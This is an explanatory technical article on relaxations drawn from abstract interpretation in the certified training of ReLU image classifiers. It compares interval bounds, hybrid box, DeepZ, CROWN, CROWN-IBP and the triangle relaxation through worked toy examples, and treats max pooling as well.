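# Relaxations from abstract interpretation in the certified training of neural networks

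## What is a relaxation, and why train a network on one?

Certified training methods fit neural networks so that a program can afterwards prove how they behave when their inputs change slightly. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which take in a list of pixel values and output a score, called a logit, for each class. The class with the highest logit is the network's answer. The proof has to cover every small change to the pixels, and there are too many to try. Gehr, Mirman and colleagues (2018), in *AI2*, counted more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ ways of brightening 84 pixels of one handwritten digit. The methods therefore compute with a relaxation, a simpler set that contains every output a layer can produce for the given inputs. If every point in that set gives the right answer, the network does too.

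### Adversarial examples and the robustness question

A network can score well on ordinary test images and still fail on images that look the same to a person. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimiser to find a tiny change to each that would alter its label. They found one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. They made AlexNet, a large image classifier of the time, label assorted photographs as ostriches with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise does much less harm. Handwritten digits under noise so heavy that people could hardly read them were still classified correctly about half the time, while optimised changes about a sixteenth of the size brought accuracy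 to zero.

Many of these examples also fool a second network trained on different data, so the flaw is not specific to one training run. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out that linear classifiers have it too. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) suggests that the flaw persists.

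Whether a network is robust at an image x is a yes-or-no question once we fix a perturbation radius ε, the largest change allowed to any single input value. The allowed inputs x′ form a box around x, called the ℓ∞ ball, because each pixel can change by up to ε independently of the others. We write zᵢ(x′) for the logit of the correct class minus the logit of a wrong class i. The network is robust at x if zᵢ(x′) > 0 for every wrong class i and every x′ in the box.

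*Optimization and Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) gives a network small enough to work by hand. It has one input x and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(0, x − 1) and h₂ = max(0, 2x + 1), where max(0, ·) is the ReLU, the usual nonlinearity in these networks. The logits are 2h₁ + h₂ + 1 for class 0 and −h₁ + h₂ + 2 for class 1. For x between −1 and 1, h₁ is zero, so class 1 always leads by exactly 1 and the network is robust on that interval. Robustness fails if the interval extends to x = 2, where the logits are 8 for class 0 and 6 for class 1. Verifiers bound the differences zᵢ instead of each logit separately because the logits' ranges can overlap even when one class always wins. Over [−1, 1], the two logits range over [1, 4] and [2, 5], although class 1 wins at every point.

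An exact answer takes a lot of computation on larger networks. The question can be restated as whether some allowed input produces a wrong answer. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, proved that the general form of this problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, repairing flaws in a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues. A proposed counterexample is therefore quick to check, but no known algorithm is sure to find one in time that grows only polynomially with the network. Their proof also shows that the difficulty is determining which ReLUs are on and which are off. Once these settings are fixed, the network is linear and linear programming settles the rest quickly, but k undecided ReLUs have up to 2ᵏ settings. Only unstable ReLUs, whose input can be negative or positive within the box, count towards k, because the others have a single setting.

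Verification remains hard in several simpler cases. Sälzer and Lange also showed that it is NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. In *Complexity of Deciding Injectivity and Surjectivity of ReLU Neural Networks*, Froese, Grillo and Skutella (2024) consider the version that asks whether a property holds for all inputs, which is coNP-hard because it is the complement of an NP-hard problem. They proved hardness for two-layer networks on any input region that contains an open set, so using a smaller box does not make the problem easy. *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) finds verification hard at a width of four neurons for ReLU and six for common smooth activations.

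### Abstract interpretation, from programs to networks

Software engineers met a similar obstacle decades earlier, because no fully automatic tool can give the right verdict on the correctness of every program. *Abstract interpretation* (Cousot and Cousot, 1977) sets out a theory of how such a tool can err without missing real errors. An analyser replaces the exact set of values that a variable can take with a coarser description, such as an interval, and runs the program on these descriptions. The descriptions cover every real behaviour, but they can also include errors that the program can never reach, which cause false alarms. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) gives the example of Astrée, an analyser that checks aircraft control software for run-time errors and can analyse programs of a few million lines with very few false alarms.

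Gehr and colleagues carried the theory over to neural networks in a system called AI2. A feedforward network is in some ways a convenient program to analyse, since it has no loops and consists of linear maps with simple case distinctions between them. The theory needs an abstract domain, a family of shapes that a computer can store compactly; boxes are the simplest. A concretisation function γ maps a stored shape a to the set of points it stands for. For each layer f there is an abstract transformer T, which takes the shape going in and returns a shape for what comes out. The transformer is sound if, for every shape a,

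{ f(x) : x ∈ γ(a) } ⊆ γ(T(a)).

Soundness means that the computed shape contains every real output. It carries over from layer to layer, so one can push a shape that covers the whole perturbation box through the network and inspect the final shape. If the correct logit is the largest at every point of that shape, the network is provably robust on the box. If it is not the largest at some point, the check is inconclusive, because the network may be unable to produce that point. Papers on training mostly call these over-approximations relaxations, and call a relaxation tight when it adds few such spurious points.

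How much extra a domain includes depends on the shapes it uses. Gehr and colleagues take four points, (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and apply the map (x₁, x₂) → (2x₁ − x₂, x₂). The first output is never below −1 on these points. But the smallest box around them also contains (0, 3), where the first output is −3, so boxes cannot prove that the first output stays at or above −2. A zonotope, a centrally symmetric shape that can record how coordinates vary together, proves this with a lower bound of exactly −2. On real networks, AI2 also proved substantially more properties with zonotopes than with boxes. It handled convolutional networks with 53,000 neurons, which were too large for the exact methods of the day.

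Boxes do well enough on some functions. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025), in *CTBENCH*, illustrate interval bounds with the toy network

y = 2 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The sum lies in [−1, 1] + [−1, 1] = [−2, 2]. The ReLU cuts off the negative part and leaves [0, 2]. Subtracting this from 2 gives [0, 2] again, so y ≥ 0 for every allowed input. The bounds are exact here, since y reaches 0 at (1, 1) and 2 at (−1, −1).

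After a small change to the example, interval bounds are no longer tight enough. Let y = 2 + x₁ − ReLU(x₁ + x₂). Intervals now give 2 + [−1, 1] − [0, 2] = [−1, 3]. The true range is [1, 3], because y equals 2 + x₁ where the sum is negative and 2 − x₂ where it is positive, and both expressions are always at least 1. The interval calculation treats the two occurrences of x₁ as independent, so its lower bound combines x₁ = −1 in one place with x₁ = 1 in the other. If y is the correct logit minus its only rival, the network is robust with a margin of at least 1, but interval bounds cannot prove that it is robust.

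### The inequality behind the training methods

Certified training changes the network, rather than improving the verifier, so that a quickly computed bound is good enough. It starts from a formulation that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) took from robust optimisation in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Robust training picks weights that minimise the average of the worst loss in the box around each training image, whereas ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images themselves. This is a min-max problem, with an inner maximisation over perturbations and an outer minimisation over weights.

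Computing the inner maximum exactly is as hard as verification, so every practical method approximates it. An attack approximates it from below. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, starts at a point in the box, then repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss and clips the result back into the box. The final input lies in the box, so its loss cannot exceed the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. This is decent evidence that gradient attacks seldom miss a much higher loss, though they concede that it does not rule out isolated points where the loss is higher.

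A relaxation approximates the maximum from above. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the logit differences:

L = log(1 + Σ exp(−zᵢ)), summed over the wrong classes i.

It grows whenever some zᵢ shrinks. A sound relaxation supplies a lower bound on each zᵢ over the whole box, and putting those bounds into the formula gives a number that no allowed input can exceed. Together the two approximations yield the inequality that De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2023), in *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, use to organise the subject:

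adversarial loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss on relaxed bounds.

Adversarial training minimises the left side, and certified training in its original form minimises the right side, the loss on relaxed bounds. If that loss is below log 2 (about 0.69) for an image, every bound on zᵢ must be positive, so the bounds computed in training are already a proof that the network is robust on that image.

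In the second toy network the smallest difference is 1, and a gradient attack finds it easily, so the adversarial loss and the true worst-case loss are both about 0.31. The interval bound of −1 gives a loss of 1.31. Adversarial training has little left to improve, but training on intervals can still tighten the bound. Halving the weights inside the ReLU, so that y = 2 + x₁ − ReLU((x₁ + x₂)/2), raises the interval bound from −1 to 0 while the true minimum stays at 1, which makes the network easier to certify but no more robust.

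Adversarially trained networks resist attacks well but are hard to certify. When Mao and colleagues tried to certify networks trained with PGD, their verifier failed on all of the first ten test images in every setting, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Networks trained on relaxed bounds are easy to certify but have lower ordinary accuracy (De Palma, 2026, *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*). The most successful recent methods train on a loss that combines attacks with relaxed bounds.

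### Verification after training

A verifier that runs a relaxation only once is incomplete, because although positive lower bounds on every zᵢ are a proof, a negative bound leaves the image undecided. A complete verifier decides every case, given enough time. It usually does this by branch-and-bound, which splits an undecided problem into parts and bounds each part separately. Most often it splits on an unstable ReLU, treating "on" and "off" as two cases. On the second toy network one split is enough, since y is 2 + x₁ in one case and 2 − x₂ in the other, and both are at least 1. With many unstable ReLUs, the number of cases can grow exponentially. The verifier also runs attacks, because a single successful attack proves that the image is not robust. Charon, the verifier built by Anderson and colleagues, combines attacks and bounding in this way, but it splits the input region instead of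 the ReLUs.

The relaxation used in training need not match the one used for verification afterwards, so a network trained with a loose relaxation can still get tight certificates. Training computes bounds for every image in every pass over the data and needs gradients through them, so the bounds must be quick to compute. Verification happens once per test image and can take minutes. Early methods used the same relaxation for both. Now researchers commonly train with interval bounds and certify with a branch-and-bound verifier whose relaxations are much tighter, such as MN-BaB, which Mao and colleagues use.

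Any such proof is about a mathematical model of the network. Urban and Miné note that complete verifiers typically reason about real numbers and ignore the rounding errors of actual computers. Some tools do account for rounding, including DeepZ, the zonotope verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues presented in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (2018).

### What the experiments measure

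Papers in this field report three percentages over a test set.

- **Clean accuracy** is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Many papers call it natural or standard accuracy.
- **Certified accuracy** is the share for which a verifier proves that no allowed perturbation changes the correct answer.
- **Adversarial accuracy** is the share on which every attack that the experimenters tried has failed.

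The share of images on which the network is truly robust lies between certified and adversarial accuracy. The gap between the two consists of images that the verifier could not certify and the attack could not break. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network. Mao and colleagues complain that papers often compare their own results with figures from earlier work that used a different verifier or a smaller time budget.

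The standard benchmarks are small images with fixed radii, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Images | Radius ε |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 × 28 greyscale handwritten digits | 0.1 and 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 × 32 colour photographs in ten classes | 2/255 and 8/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64 × 64 colour photographs | 1/255 |

Most comparisons use the same network, CNN7, which has seven convolutional and linear layers with a ReLU after every layer except the last. Mao and colleagues use a version with over ten million parameters. They test only the ℓ∞ ball, because no deterministic method of certified training yet scales to networks of this size under other measures of distance.

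## How does each relaxation bound a ReLU network?

A ReLU network alternates linear layers with ReLUs, so a relaxation needs one rule for each. A ReLU takes an input v, with bounds l ≤ v ≤ u, and outputs h = max(0, v). If l ≥ 0, the output is v, and if u ≤ 0, it is zero. Both cases are linear and need no approximation. If l < 0 < u, the ReLU is called unstable, and its graph over [l, u] bends at zero. A relaxation encloses this graph in a convex shape, usually the region between one straight line below it and another above. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) brought the fast verifiers of the time into a single framework of this kind, in which they differ mainly in the lines they choose.

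A small network is enough to compare the choices. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, use it to illustrate one of the methods below:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ in [−1, 1].

The two ReLUs have inputs v₁ and v₂ and outputs h₁ and h₂. Both inputs range over [−2, 2], so both ReLUs are unstable. The output y equals 0, x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂ or 2x₁, depending on which ReLUs are active. None of these can exceed 2, and the true range of y is [0, 2].

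### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation (IBP) keeps a lower and an upper number for each neuron and nothing else. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, pass a box through a linear layer in terms of its centre μ = (l + u)/2 and its radius r = (u − l)/2. If the layer has weights W and biases b, the new centre and radius are

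μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. The new bounds are μ′ − r′ and μ′ + r′. The absolute values express the worst case, in which every input sits at whichever end of its range pushes the output furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so its bounds are simply max(0, l) and max(0, u).

The centre form needs two matrix multiplications per linear layer, whereas working with l and u directly would need four. Bounding the whole network takes about as much computation as two ordinary forward passes, which is less than any other relaxation here requires.

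In the example, the inputs have centre 0 and radius 1. The first linear layer gives v₁ and v₂ the radius 1 + 1 = 2, so both lie in [−2, 2], and after the ReLUs h₁ and h₂ lie in [0, 2]. Each neuron's range is exact up to this point. The last layer adds the two intervals to get [0, 4], which is looser than necessary because it treats h₁ and h₂ as independent. They cannot both be 2, since h₁ = 2 requires x₂ = 1 and h₂ = 2 requires x₂ = −1.

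Gowal and colleagues avoid some of this error at the output by merging the last linear layer with the subtraction of logits and bounding each logit difference directly.

### Hybrid box

Intervals also lose precision when no ReLU is unstable. Adding a bias of 2 to both ReLU inputs gives y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 2) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + 2). Both inputs now lie in [0, 4], so each ReLU returns its input unchanged and y = 4 + 2x₁, with range [2, 6]. Interval bounds give [0, 4] + [0, 4] = [0, 8].

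The hybrid box (hBox) recovers the exact answer because it remembers how neurons depend on the inputs. It belongs to a family of shapes called hybrid zonotopes, which Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2019), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, define by writing each neuron as

c + dβ + e₁ε₁ + … + eₘεₘ.

Here c is the centre, and β and every εⱼ can take any value in [−1, 1]. All neurons share the error terms εⱼ, which represent how their values vary together. Each neuron also has its own β, which represents uncertainty unrelated to the other neurons. Without the shared error terms, the formula describes an interval with centre c and radius d.

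A linear layer applies W to the centres and shared coefficients, which is exact. It applies |W| to the sizes d of the private errors, as interval propagation does. A stable ReLU leaves the formula unchanged or sets it to zero. At an unstable ReLU, the hybrid box discards the formula and keeps only the range [0, u], stored as a centre c = u/2 and a private error of size d = u/2.

With the bias of 2, the shared errors are the inputs, ε₁ = x₁ and ε₂ = x₂. The ReLU inputs, 2 + ε₁ + ε₂ and 2 + ε₁ − ε₂, sum to 4 + 2ε₁, which gives the bounds [2, 6]. Without the bias, both ReLUs are unstable, so the hybrid box drops these formulas and gives the same bounds as the interval relaxation, [0, 4].

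The hybrid box can never do worse than intervals, since at every ReLU it uses either the same range or an exact equation. It can therefore certify every image that intervals can, and Jovanović and colleagues call such a relaxation strictly tighter. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (Balauca, Müller and colleagues, 2024) compares intervals, hybrid box, CROWN and CROWN-IBP. Among these four, intervals and hybrid box are the only pair with a guaranteed order.

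An unstable ReLU adds no shared errors, so their number, m, does not grow with depth. Each shared error must pass separately through every linear layer, so the analysis takes roughly m times as much computation as a forward pass. With one shared error per pixel, m can be in the thousands for an image. Mirman and colleagues let the designer control m with "abstract layers", which convert private errors into shared ones, or shared into private, during the analysis and do not change the network's output in normal use.

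### DeepZ

DeepZ, the zonotope verifier of Singh and colleagues, keeps part of the formula even at an unstable ReLU. It bounds the output by two parallel lines:

λv ≤ h ≤ λv − λl, with λ = u/(u − l).

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph, (l, 0) and (u, u). The lower line has the same slope and passes through the origin. *PaRoT* (Ayers, Eiras and colleagues, 2020) derives this shape as the parallelogram of smallest area around the graph and extends the construction to other activation functions.

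Parallel lines fit the zonotope format neatly. The ReLU multiplies the existing formula by λ, shifts it up by −λl/2, and adds one new shared error of size −λl/2 to cover the gap between the lines. In the example l = −2 and u = 2, so λ = 1/2 and the new error has size 1/2:

h₁ = ½(ε₁ + ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₃ and h₂ = ½(ε₁ − ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₄.

Their sum is y = 1 + ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄, with range 1 ± 2, or [−1, 3]. The two ε₂ terms cancel, so DeepZ lowers the upper bound from 4 to 3. Its lower bound is looser than the interval one because the line v/2 falls to −1 at v = −2, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Neither relaxation therefore contains the other on this network.

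The balance depends on the input region. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, analyse the same network with both inputs in [0, 1]. Now v₁ lies in [0, 2] and is stable, and only the second ReLU adds an error. The DeepZ rule gives [0, 2.5], which is better than the interval result of [0, 3] and no worse at the bottom. (Athavale and colleagues print [0, 3], because they make the new error term twice as large as DeepZ does.)

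Several groups reached the same bounds independently. The convex adversarial polytope (CAP) of Wong and Kolter comes from the dual of a linear program, while Fast-Lin and Neurify use linear bounds. Jovanović and colleagues treat all of them as one relaxation because they give identical results. The extra errors add computation, since a network with L layers of n neurons can collect up to n new ones per layer, and every later layer must carry them all. Computation therefore grows as L²n³, compared with Ln² for an ordinary forward pass. PaRoT avoids this growth with a compromise between DeepZ and the hybrid box. It keeps the slope λ on the shared errors but stores each ReLU's new error as a private one.

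### CROWN and back-substitution

CROWN uses the same upper line as DeepZ, but its lower line need not be parallel to it. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) observed in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* that h ≥ av is a valid lower bound for any slope a between 0 and 1. DeepZ always uses a = λ. CROWN uses a = 1 if u is larger than |l| and a = 0 if it is smaller, to minimize the area between the line and the ReLU. DeepPoly, which appeared soon afterwards, is mathematically the same relaxation.

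Lines with different slopes do not fit into a zonotope, so CROWN computes its bounds by back-substitution. To find a lower bound on y:

1. Write y as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last ReLU layer.
2. Replace each ReLU output by its lower line if its weight is positive, and by its upper line if its weight is negative.
3. Substitute the linear layer that produced the ReLU inputs, and collect the terms that belong to the same neuron.
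4. Repeat until only the network's inputs remain, which gives y ≥ p·x + q.

Over a box of radius ε around the image x₀, the minimum of the linear function p·x + q is p·x₀ + q − ε Σ|pⱼ|. Exchanging the two lines gives an upper bound in the same way. In matrix form, each step back multiplies the current row of coefficients by a diagonal matrix of slopes and then by the weights of the previous layer.

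In the example both weights are +1, so the upper bound uses both upper lines:

y ≤ (½v₁ + 1) + (½v₂ + 1) = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

For the lower bound, let the two lower lines have slopes a₁ and a₂. Then

y ≥ a₁(x₁ + x₂) + a₂(x₁ − x₂) ≥ −2 max(a₁, a₂).

The lower bound in this example depends on the slope. DeepZ's slope of 1/2 gives −1, a slope of 1 gives −2, and a slope of 0 gives the exact bound, 0. The example is a tie, with u = |l|. In their original paper, Zhang, Weng and colleagues use slope 1 for ties, which makes the bounds [−2, 3]. Later papers use slope 0, which makes them [0, 3].

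A tie is a special case, but the weakness it exposes is general. Add a bias of 0.1 to both ReLU inputs, so that they range over [−1.9, 2.1]. Every version of CROWN now picks slope 1, and the lower bound is 2x₁ + 0.2 ≥ −1.8. DeepZ gives about −0.95 and intervals still give 0. The rule picks the best line for a ReLU in isolation and takes no account of how the rest of the network uses that ReLU's output. CROWN is usually tighter than DeepZ and intervals, but it is not guaranteed to be tighter than either. (The lower bound has also jumped from 0 to −1.8 after a small change in the network, which matters for training.)

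The freedom to choose the slope increases the radius that can be certified on ordinary networks. Zhang, Weng and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network with 1,024 neurons per layer, averaging over 100 images. CROWN certified a radius of 0.00169, 26% larger than Fast-Lin's 0.00134, but took 17 seconds per image instead of 9.

Back-substitution for the output takes fairly little computation, but the lines at each ReLU depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to bound every hidden neuron by a separate back-substitution. As with DeepZ, the computation grows as L²n³. *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2019) expresses this as a factor of Ln over a forward pass, so ten layers of 1,000 neurons take about as much computation as 10,000 forward passes. Convolutional layers add to this because graphics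 processors have no efficient operation for multiplying two convolutions, and existing programs have to unfold at least one of them into a large matrix. This much computation is practical for verification, and CROWN certified networks of more than 10,000 neurons in about a minute on a single processor core. In training, however, Jovanović and colleagues ran out of memory with CROWN on a CIFAR-10 network of only four layers.

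### CROWN-IBP

Most of CROWN's computation goes into bounding the hidden neurons, and CROWN-IBP avoids it by bounding them with intervals. A single forward interval pass computes l and u for every ReLU, and a single back-substitution from the output then uses them to set CROWN's lines. CROWN-IBP is also the name of a training method that mixes these bounds with plain interval bounds, so Jovanović and colleagues write CROWN-IBP (R) for the relaxation alone.

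The backward pass carries one row of coefficients per class instead of one per hidden neuron. It therefore takes about as much computation as one forward pass per class, or ten passes on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and this computation grows linearly with depth. Because the backward pass starts from the small final layer, it can also go back through convolutions using transposed convolutions, which graphics processors support.

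With a single hidden layer, CROWN-IBP and CROWN give the same bounds, since interval bounds are exact for the first linear layer. With a second hidden layer, they can differ. Let z = ReLU(y − 3.5), with y as before. The true y never exceeds 2, so z is always 0. CROWN gives y ≤ 3, which is enough to show that the new ReLU is always off, so its bound on z is exactly 0. CROWN-IBP uses the interval bound y ≤ 4, so it treats the new ReLU as unstable, with l = −3.5 and u = 0.5. The upper line is then z ≤ y/8, and back-substitution with y ≤ 3 gives z ≤ 0.375. Plain intervals give z ≤ 0.5. CROWN-IBP's bound falls between the other two here, as it usually does in experiments, but Balauca and colleagues point out that this isn't guaranteed.

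### The triangle and its limits

CROWN chooses between two lower lines, h ≥ 0 and h ≥ v. Imposing both, together with the upper chord, gives a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). This triangle is the convex hull of the ReLU's graph over [l, u], the smallest convex shape that contains the graph. Every other convex relaxation of the same ReLU with the same l and u must therefore contain the triangle. Back-substitution can use only one lower line at a time, so using the triangle requires solving a separate linear program for each bound.

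For an unstable ReLU, the shapes differ considerably in area: u(u − l) for the box, u|l| for DeepZ's parallelogram, min(u, |l|)(u − l)/2 for CROWN, and u|l|/2 for the triangle. The table gives these areas for the two ReLUs in the example, along with the bounds on y. It also gives the computation each relaxation needs, as a growth rate for L layers of n neurons, with m shared errors and k classes.

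| Relaxation | Lower bound on h | Upper bound on h | Area on [−2, 2] | Bounds on y | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | u | 8 | [0, 4] | Ln² |
| Hybrid box | 0 | u | 8 | [0, 4] | mLn² |
| DeepZ | λv | λ(v − l) | 4 | [−1, 3] | L²n³ |
| CROWN | 0 or v | λ(v − l) | 4 | [0, 3] | L²n³ |
| CROWN-IBP | 0 or v | λ(v − l) | 4 | [0, 3] | kLn² |
| Triangle | 0 and v | λ(v − l) | 2 | [0, 3] | linear programs |

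The triangle has half the area of CROWN's shape but gives the same bounds on y. Salman and colleagues found something similar on real networks. They used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the linear programs exactly for networks trained in various ways on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The exact solution certified only slightly larger radii than the CAP bounds of Wong and Kolter. The smallest perturbation PGD needed to fool the network was consistently 1.5 to 5 times larger than the certified radius. Part of that gap may exist because PGD missed smaller perturbations, but much of it remained when they compared the bounds with an exact solver in the cases where they could run one. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It applies to every method that relaxes each ReLU separately as a function of its input v, whether the method works on the original problem or its dual.

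The triangle is optimal only in that restricted sense. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents a significantly stronger relaxation that still treats one neuron at a time. It is stronger because it considers the neuron's inputs separately instead of only their sum. In the worked example x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives y ≤ 2, which is exact. The triangle cannot express either inequality, because it uses only the range of each neuron's summed input, not the separate contributions of x₁ and x₂.

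### Measuring tightness

Few pairs of relaxations have a guaranteed order of tightness, so researchers compare them by experiment. Jovanović and colleagues fix a trained network and choose 100 radii, starting from zero. At each radius, they measure the share of test images that a relaxation can certify. Plotted against the radius, this share starts near the network's clean accuracy and falls to zero. The curve falls later for a tighter relaxation, so they use the area under it to measure tightness.

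They did this for eight networks. The table gives the areas for three convolutional ones, with shares in per cent.

| Relaxation | MNIST, ordinary training | MNIST, PGD training at ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | 1.94 | 0.02 |
| Hybrid box | 1.76 | 10.45 | 0.09 |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 8.85 | 0.04 |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 20.97 | 0.25 |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 22.75 | 0.28 |

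Dividing an area by 100 gives roughly the average radius certified per test image. On the ordinary MNIST network this is about 0.034 for CROWN and 0.007 for intervals. CROWN came first, DeepZ second and intervals last on all eight networks. The order in the middle is less settled than later papers citing it suggest, because CROWN-IBP beat the hybrid box on five networks and lost to it on three.

These areas depend on the network as well as the relaxation, and the networks here had ordinary or adversarial training. Training a network on a relaxation can reverse the order. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained a four-layer MNIST network on interval bounds and then certified it at ε = 0.3 in three ways. Intervals certified 89.3% of the test images, CROWN 34.7% and CAP 2.2%. The worked example shows the reason on a small scale. Intervals never let a ReLU's output fall below zero, while DeepZ's lower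 line always does at an unstable ReLU and CROWN's sometimes does. If a network's weights suit intervals, that difference can be enough to make interval bounds the tighter ones. A paper that calls CROWN tighter than intervals is therefore describing networks that were not trained on intervals.

### Why training stops short of the tightest methods

Verifiers have better bounds than any in the tables above, but Jovanović and colleagues describe the more expensive methods as too slow for training.

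One such method, α-CROWN, treats the slope of each lower line, which CROWN fixes, as a variable and adjusts it by gradient steps until the final bound stops improving. In the worked example the bound is −2 max(a₁, a₂), and the search would drive both slopes to 0. In training, this search would have to run for every image and be repeated after each update of the weights. The verifier β-CROWN, which adds constraints from case splits, can even give tighter bounds than the triangle in practice, though not when both use the same bounds on the hidden neurons. Jovanović and colleagues explain that β-CROWN also optimises these hidden bounds, which the usual triangle computation leaves fixed.

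Multi-neuron relaxations constrain several ReLUs jointly. The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 would make the worked example exact, but finding useful inequalities like this and solving with them takes a lot of computation on a large network, and the number of possible groups of neurons grows quickly.

Besides requiring a lot of computation, branch-and-bound usually provides no useful gradient for training. On the worked example, it would split both ReLUs into on and off, find that y is linear in each of the four cases, and return exactly [0, 2]. In normal use, however, the verifier stops as soon as it has a proof or a counterexample. The resulting yes-or-no verdict stays constant under almost every small change of the weights, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Balauca and colleagues use a method that needs only the value of the loss, not its gradient. It samples the loss at many randomly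 shifted copies of the weights, so each update requires many evaluations of the bound.

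## How are pooling layers and activations other than ReLU relaxed?

Many image classifiers contain pooling layers, which shrink an image by replacing each small window of neurons, often 2 × 2, with a single value. Max pooling takes the largest value in the window, and average pooling takes the mean. Some networks also use a smooth function such as the sigmoid instead of the ReLU. To handle any of these layers, a relaxation needs only a sound rule for the new operation, because the rest of the calculation stays the same.

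### Max pooling

A maximum never falls when one of its inputs grows. Its smallest possible value therefore occurs when every input is at its lower bound, and its largest when every input is at its upper bound. For inputs with bounds lᵢ and uᵢ, the interval rule is

[max lᵢ, max uᵢ].

*SHIELD* (2025), a method for training one network on a series of tasks with interval bounds, bounds the maximum of several inputs by the largest of their lower bounds and the largest of their upper bounds. If a lies in [0, 2] and b in [1, 3], then max(a, b) lies in [1, 3]. These bounds are exact when a and b can vary independently. Inside a network they usually depend on the same pixels, so the bounds can be loose. For example, if x lies in [−1, 1], the maximum of x and −x is |x|, which lies in [0, 1], but the rule gives [−1, 1].

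Zonotopes and CROWN need a linear description of the output, which is easy to find when one input dominates. If a were in [0, 0.5], b would always be the larger, so the relaxation could copy b's formula and lose nothing. With a in [0, 2] neither input dominates. CROWN, in its DeepPoly version, then takes the input with the highest lower bound as the line below and the highest upper bound as a constant above:

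b ≤ max(a, b) ≤ 3.

A zonotope analysis can represent the maximum by the interval [1, 3], stored as a new error term, but this loses all dependence on earlier neurons. It can keep more of the dependence by splitting into the cases a ≥ b and b ≥ a and enclosing both results in one new zonotope. However, the part of a zonotope that satisfies one of these inequalities is generally not a zonotope, so the analysis has to add spurious points at each step. A 2 × 2 window also has four cases instead of two.

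Another option is to get rid of the maximum altogether. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, describe a verifier that replaces max pooling with linear layers and ReLUs through the identity

max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b).

Any relaxation of the ReLU then also covers max pooling. In the example, a − b lies in [−3, 1], so the new ReLU is unstable. DeepZ bounds it with slope 1/4 and puts the maximum in [0.75, 3.5], which is looser than [1, 3] at both ends. Interval bounds are also looser for the rewritten maximum than for the original, because they add [1, 3] and [0, 1] to get [1, 4].

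In exchange, the rewritten version keeps the link between the maximum and its inputs, which can matter later in the network. For example, if the next layer subtracts b, the result, max(a, b) − b, lies in [0, 1]. The table compares the rules on this expression, on the maximum itself and on max(x, −x).

| Rule | max(a, b) | max(a, b) − b | max(x, −x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range | [1, 3] | [0, 1] | [0, 1] |
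| Intervals, direct | [1, 3] | [−2, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| Intervals, rewritten | [1, 4] | [−2, 3] | [−1, 3] |
| CROWN, direct | [1, 3] | [0, 2] | [−1, 1] |
| CROWN, rewritten | [1, 3.5] | [0, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| DeepZ, rewritten | [0.75, 3.5] | [−0.75, 1] | [0, 1] |

No rule is best in all three columns. PyRAT runs intervals alongside its other relaxations by default and intersects the results, which helps in cases like these. Some looseness is unavoidable, since single-neuron relaxations provably cannot bound any ReLU encoding of max(a, b) exactly on every box.

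Rewriting also makes the network deeper, because the identity handles only two values at a time. A 2 × 2 window takes two rounds of pairwise maxima, and Lemesle and colleagues put the total for a k × k window at about 2 log₂ k extra convolution and ReLU steps. An older version of the identity wrote b as ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) to make the whole expression consist of ReLUs. This makes the convolutions 50% larger and adds two more unstable ReLUs whenever b can change sign. For b in [−1, 1], DeepZ would bound ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) by [−1.5, 1.5], although the expression equals b.

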